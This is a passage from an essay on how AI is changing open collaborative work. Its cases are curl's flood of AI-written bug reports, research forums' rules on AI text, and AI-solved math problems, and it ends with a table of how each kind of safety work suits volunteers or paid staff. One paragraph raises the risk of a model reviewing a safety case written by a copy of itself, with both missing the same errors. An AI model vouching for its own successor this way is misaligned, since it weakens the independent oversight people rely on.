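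The same imbalance nearly overwhelmed curl. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and in 2025 people began sending in large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. LWN, a Linux news site, lists what Stenberg tried. He added a form requiring people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

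Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless reports had almost disappeared by April, although nearly everyone now used AI. About 15–16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before the flood, and more of the others described ordinary bugs. Reports also arrived at twice the 2025 rate. By May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry.

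Better reports did not reduce the work because the number of reports grew. As a rough illustration, suppose 30 reports arrive in a month, 15% are right, and each takes two hours to check. The maintainers spend 60 hours checking and find four or five vulnerabilities, which they then have to fix. If a filter removed half the false reports without losing any true ones, checking would still take about 35 hours. In 2024, with a quarter as many reports, it would have taken 15 hours without any filter.

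In July 2026 the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the relief of reviewing new features and improving the documentation again. The backlog the maintainers feared did not arrive. In the first week after reopening they received seven reports and confirmed one, Stenberg wrote on 8 August. By early October, however, 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for a single release, and one was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high severity, according to Stenberg's blog. Attackers can search the code with the same AI tools that reporters use, so a project can't refuse reports for long without some risk.

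The tools that safety researchers share could have the same problem. An AI agent can write a new benchmark for EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check whether its scores are right. A subtly wrong benchmark is harder to catch than a false bug report, because it produces a score without describing a failure that somebody can try to reproduce. Newcomers are also harder to judge, since an agent may now be able to complete Scotti's trial task for a few dollars. His other requirement, keeping up with group meetings, has probably become the better test.

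### Rules for AI-written contributions

Research forums have responded with rules about AI-written text. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of AI safety, decided in 2025 that unedited or lightly edited AI text did not usually meet its standards. It now forbids first-time writers to submit any AI text. Under its 2026 rules, established users must put AI text in marked blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. One established author objected in a LessWrong comment that several of his popular posts would need to be marked as AI text, and that readers would take this as advice to ignore them.

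The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted hasty AI-written text and said they had substantially edited it. Since July 2026 the forum has labelled posts automatically, using the score from a detector called Pangram.

The preprint server arXiv allows AI use, but anyone who submits inappropriate AI content, such as invented references, faces a one-year ban. After that, their papers must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them (Ars Technica, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, explained that each author is fully responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). This is awkward for large volunteer projects. If one of a paper's 42 authors adds an invented reference, the other 41 are also responsible for it, though they may never have looked at it,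 so somebody has to check every reference before submission.

curl's experience suggests that AI involvement is a poor guide to quality, since the reports went from mostly worthless to mostly good while people used more AI, not less. Forums have a better excuse for relying on it, because their readers can't test every argument and want to know that a person stands behind it. Projects that accept code or experimental results can ask for something more useful, such as a short script that reproduces the bug or recalculates the reported number. The contributor's AI can write the script, and the maintainer can run it without caring who did.

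### Do crowds still matter when AI solves open problems?

AI now does much of the work that Polymath once gathered dozens of mathematicians to do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

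For a few months before May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results on the Erdős problems. Bloom had expected the companies to solve most of them because they had better internal models. Then the companies' advantages began to matter. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100–1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A hobbyist can afford a few such attempts, but needs luck or good judgement to pick the right problems.

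Some experts have left. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no point in trying any more, and Tao has stepped back from the community. Van Doorn continues because he enjoys it. He admits that the models are better at mathematics than he is, but says his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

The companies also relied on work people had done for Bloom's site. Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A team led by Google DeepMind then ran its Gemini model on 700 problems the site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Mathematicians have also built on AI results. After the unit distance proof, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture.

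Checking still needs people, even though 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with complete proofs in Lean. By 10 October, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Most AI-written mathematics doesn't get the large audience those proofs had. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked, and that no human has read or will ever read.

Safety research needs outsiders more than mathematics does, because few of its questions have answers that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. If a company's model writes the argument that the company's next model is safe, and a copy of the same model reviews it, both may well miss the same errors. Volunteers with other models and no stake in the release might notice them. Volunteers are more likely to be needed to suggest failures that nobody has thought to test than to run the experiments, which agents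 can increasingly do.

### Which form suits which work?

The table shows how each kind of safety work seems best organized as of late 2026. Several rows combine volunteers with paid staff because one person can often do the creative part in an evening, while checking it takes weeks.

| Kind of work | Most suitable form | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Open community with at least one paid maintainer | Users know which features they need and report the faults they run into, but somebody has to review AI-written changes every week |
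| Replication | Volunteers or a short programme, with an experienced reviewer | Agents have made attempts cheap, and a failed replication is still worth publishing; the reviewer checks that the test was the right one |
| Interpretability of small models | Open community around shared tools | The weights are public, many experiments fit on one graphics card, and nobody needs permission to try an odd idea |
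| Audits of public datasets and benchmarks | Small funded team that also takes reports from the public | Auditors may need legal access, specialist knowledge and months of attention; outsiders can still point out suspicious items |
| Benchmark writing | Open call with paid reviewers | A crowd can supply rare knowledge and unexpected ideas, but volunteers seldom have time to verify every answer |
| Testing of frontier models | Company staff and contracted evaluators before release, hackathons afterwards | Only the first group can get the model early; once it is public, many people can look for failures at once |
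| Confidential work | Small funded team with restricted access | A public server can't choose its readers or take back a dangerous method after someone has posted it |
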